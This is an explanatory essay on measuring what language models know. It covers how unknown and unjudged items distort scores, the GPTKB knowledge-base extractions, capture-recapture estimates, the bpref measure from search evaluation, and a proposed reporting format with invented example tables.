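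An empty answer can mean "none" or "unknown", and this ambiguity can inflate a score. The people in the 2022 data had an average of 0.50 places of death each. If nobody had more than one, half of the correct sets were empty. A model with no information about these people could return an empty set every time and match the answer key for half of them. To measure what a model believes, a benchmark would need separate answers for "none" and "unknown".

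### Trying to list everything a model believes

A benchmark covers only the questions its writers thought of. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, tried to avoid this limit by letting GPT-4o-mini supply the subjects. They asked it for facts about the engineer Vannevar Bush as triples, such as (Vannevar Bush, affiliation, MIT). They then asked about MIT and every other named entity in the answers, and repeated this through ten levels. The result, GPTKB, contains 101 million triples about 2.9 million entities.

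Applying the closed-world rule to this list would be a mistake. The model gave no facts about half of the 5.8 million entities the researchers asked about. Yet every entity except Bush was on the list because the model had already mentioned it in a fact about something else. Hu and colleagues treat GPTKB as a lower bound on what the model knows, since better prompts might draw out more.

Repeating the same prompt can produce different facts. In 100 runs of a prompt about Bush, 52 gave about 21 triples each. Each distinct triple appeared in an average of 14 of those 52 runs, so on average a triple was missing from nearly three-quarters of them. Some of the missing triples were probably there in different words.

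Giordano and Razniewski (2025), in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, repeated the whole process on narrower topics, running GPT-4.1-mini ten times on each at a temperature of zero. Runs on ancient Babylon listed similar numbers of entities, about 1,670 on average, but only 33% of all the entities listed by a typical pair of runs appeared on both lists. If the two lists are equally long, about half of the entities on each are missing from the other. Even when near-identical names counted as matches, about 42% had no match.

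Evaluators could use this overlap to estimate how much a single run misses. Razniewski and colleagues describe how biologists count fish. If a biologist marks 7 fish, and 40% of the next day's catch is marked, the pond holds about 7/0.4, or 17 fish. Similarly, if half of the 1,670 Babylonian entities reappear in a second run, the model could name about 1,670/0.5, or 3,340. This assumes that all entities are equally likely to appear, but popular ones reappeared more often, which makes the estimate too low. Rewordings make it too high.

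A later version of GPTKB, built from GPT-4.1 and described in *GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), is an even clearer case against the closed-world rule. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues, 2025) found that for its most common symmetric relations, most facts appeared in only one direction. For example, GPTKB might list Elena Marsh as Paul Orton's spouse but give no spouse for Marsh. The closed-world rule would then treat Marsh as having no spouse, which contradicts Orton's entry. When Ghosh and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 for 100 missing spouse facts, it returned the expected one 9% of the time, gave an empty answer 13% of the time, and made something up in the remaining cases.

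The choice of rule also affects how accurate these lists appear. For both versions, researchers sampled triples and had another language model compare them with web search results. That model rated many triples only "plausible", meaning neither confirmed nor refuted.

| | GPTKB (GPT-4o-mini) | GPTKB v1.5 (GPT-4.1) |
|---|---|---|
| True | 31% | 75% |
| True or plausible | 92% | 80.5% |

GPT-4.1 is far more accurate than GPT-4o-mini if only confirmed triples count as correct, but less accurate if plausible ones count too. The first comparison seems closer to the truth, because in a smaller test two stronger models, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o, also had more confirmed triples than GPT-4o-mini. But the two studies used different sets of labels, so neither comparison is exact. Reporting only one figure would hide how much the result depends on triples that nobody could verify.

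### Documents that nobody judged

Researchers who evaluate search engines have long had to deal with untested items. Their test collections contain documents, search topics, and human judgments of which documents are relevant to each topic. The collections from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) average about 800,000 documents, too many to judge for every topic. Instead, as Buckley and Voorhees (2004) explain in *Retrieval Evaluation with Incomplete Information*, assessors judge a pool of 1,000 to 2,000 documents per topic, taken from the results of several dozen searches. The usual measures then treat every unjudged document as irrelevant.

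Most unjudged documents are probably irrelevant, but counting them all as irrelevant is unfair to new search engines, as the Max Planck Institute for Informatics' lecture slides *Advanced Topics in Information Retrieval* (2014) point out. An engine gets no credit for finding a relevant document that every earlier engine missed. Buttcher, Clarke and colleagues, in *Reliable Information Retrieval Evaluation With Incomplete and Biased Judgements*, call the method inherently biased against systems that didn't contribute to the pool of judged documents. A new tool for finding a model's beliefs could be penalized in the same way if evaluators counted every belief missing from an older tool's list as a false positive.

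Suppose a search engine returns six documents in this order: unjudged, relevant, irrelevant, unjudged, relevant, irrelevant. To compute average precision, a standard measure, we find the share of relevant documents among the results up to and including each relevant one, then average these shares. If the unjudged documents count as irrelevant, the shares are 1/2 and 2/5, and the score is 0.45. If both are relevant, the shares are 1, 1, 3/4 and 4/5, and the score is 0.89.

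Buckley and Voorhees proposed a measure called bpref that ignores unjudged documents. For a topic with *R* documents judged relevant, it is

$$\text{bpref} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r}\left(1 - \frac{|n \text{ ranked above } r|}{R}\right)$$

Here *r* runs over the relevant documents, and *n* stands for the first *R* documents in the results that assessors judged irrelevant. In the example, *R* is 2. The first relevant document has no judged irrelevant document before it, so it contributes 1. The second has one before it, so it contributes 1 − 1/2. The score is the average of the two, 0.75, however many unjudged documents come in between.

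Buckley and Voorhees compared the measures by deleting more and more of the judgments from old TREC results. Scores on the usual measures fell steadily, although the search results hadn't changed. Rankings of search engines by bpref stayed close to the originals until half of the judgments were gone in the noisiest collection and three-quarters were gone in another. Rankings by most of the other measures generally changed sooner.

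But they deleted judgments at random, which is the most favorable case for ignoring unjudged documents. They note that bpref is valid if, at a given rank in an engine's results, relevant and irrelevant documents are equally likely to have been judged. An engine that works in a new way might not meet this condition. A similar condition must hold for 40% to stand for all 100 attributes.

Even a measure that ranks systems well may give misleading scores. *Estimating average precision with incomplete and imperfect judgments* reports that bpref moves away from average precision as judgments become incomplete, although it still ranks systems similarly. So evaluators who test two models on the same 60 attributes may learn which model has more of them without learning what share of all 100 attributes either model has.

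### Reports that turn "not found" into "absent"

Evaluators can also apply the closed-world rule without noticing, by how they word their conclusions. In their audit of GPTKB v1.5, Ghosh and colleagues describe GPT's knowledge as "well-filtered, virtually without any sensitive content". They based this on a keyword search of the relation names in the list, which found one email address, two phone numbers, and no home addresses or incomes. But a search for "income" would miss a relation called "salary", and the prompts asked for general facts about each person, not contact details.

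The search also found the religion of 81,675 people and the sexual orientation of 4,594. Ghosh and colleagues discount most of these entries because the information was relevant to why the people were notable, as with bishops or gay rights activists. That may make the entries acceptable, but the search still found them. The researchers caution that they offer no privacy guarantees and didn't try to extract private data by attacking the model. A more accurate conclusion would be that a keyword search found contact details for at most three people, and that nobody asked the model for such details directly.

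They also infer "a critical knowledge gap" in the model from the subjects the list covers. In a sample of 1,000 entities, 60% belonged to the humanities, 0.2% to science and none to mathematics. But the researchers asked only about named entities, which favors people and films over theorems. A sample of 1,000 could also contain no mathematics even if mathematics made up as much as about 0.3% of the list, or 18,000 of its 6.1 million entities. The sample shows that the list contains little mathematics, but it doesn't test how much mathematics the model knows.

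### A format for reporting

Evaluators can avoid these problems by giving every attribute its own row, including the ones they didn't test. The results below are invented.

| Attribute | Tested? | Method | Sensitivity | Specificity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believes that Clara Schumann was married | Yes | Separate questions to verify and refute | 0.8 | 0.9 | Affirmed |
| Believes that Elena Marsh is married | Yes | Separate questions to verify and refute | 0.8 | 0.9 | Neither affirmed nor denied |
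| Believes that Elena Marsh has a sister | No | None | None | None | None |

Evaluators should report "denied" and "refused" as separate results. They should measure sensitivity and specificity on comparable attributes, and write "not measured" if they haven't. They should also name the model version and explain how they chose which attributes to test.

A second table can then summarize each group. This one uses the earlier split between well-known and obscure musicians, and every figure in it is corrected for the test's errors.

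| Group | Listed | Tested | Found | Estimate for tested attributes | Bounds for all listed attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known musicians | 50 | 40 | 20 | 57% | 46 to 66% |
| Obscure musicians | 50 | 20 | 4 | 14% | 6 to 66% |
| All | 100 | 60 | 24 | 43% | 26 to 66% |

The bounds allow for any result on the untested attributes but not for random error in the correction, so a full report would add a margin for that error. If the evaluators randomly chose which attributes to test within each group, they can also report an estimate of 36% for all 100. Otherwise, they should report only the bounds. Testing more of the attributes about obscure musicians would narrow the bounds the most.
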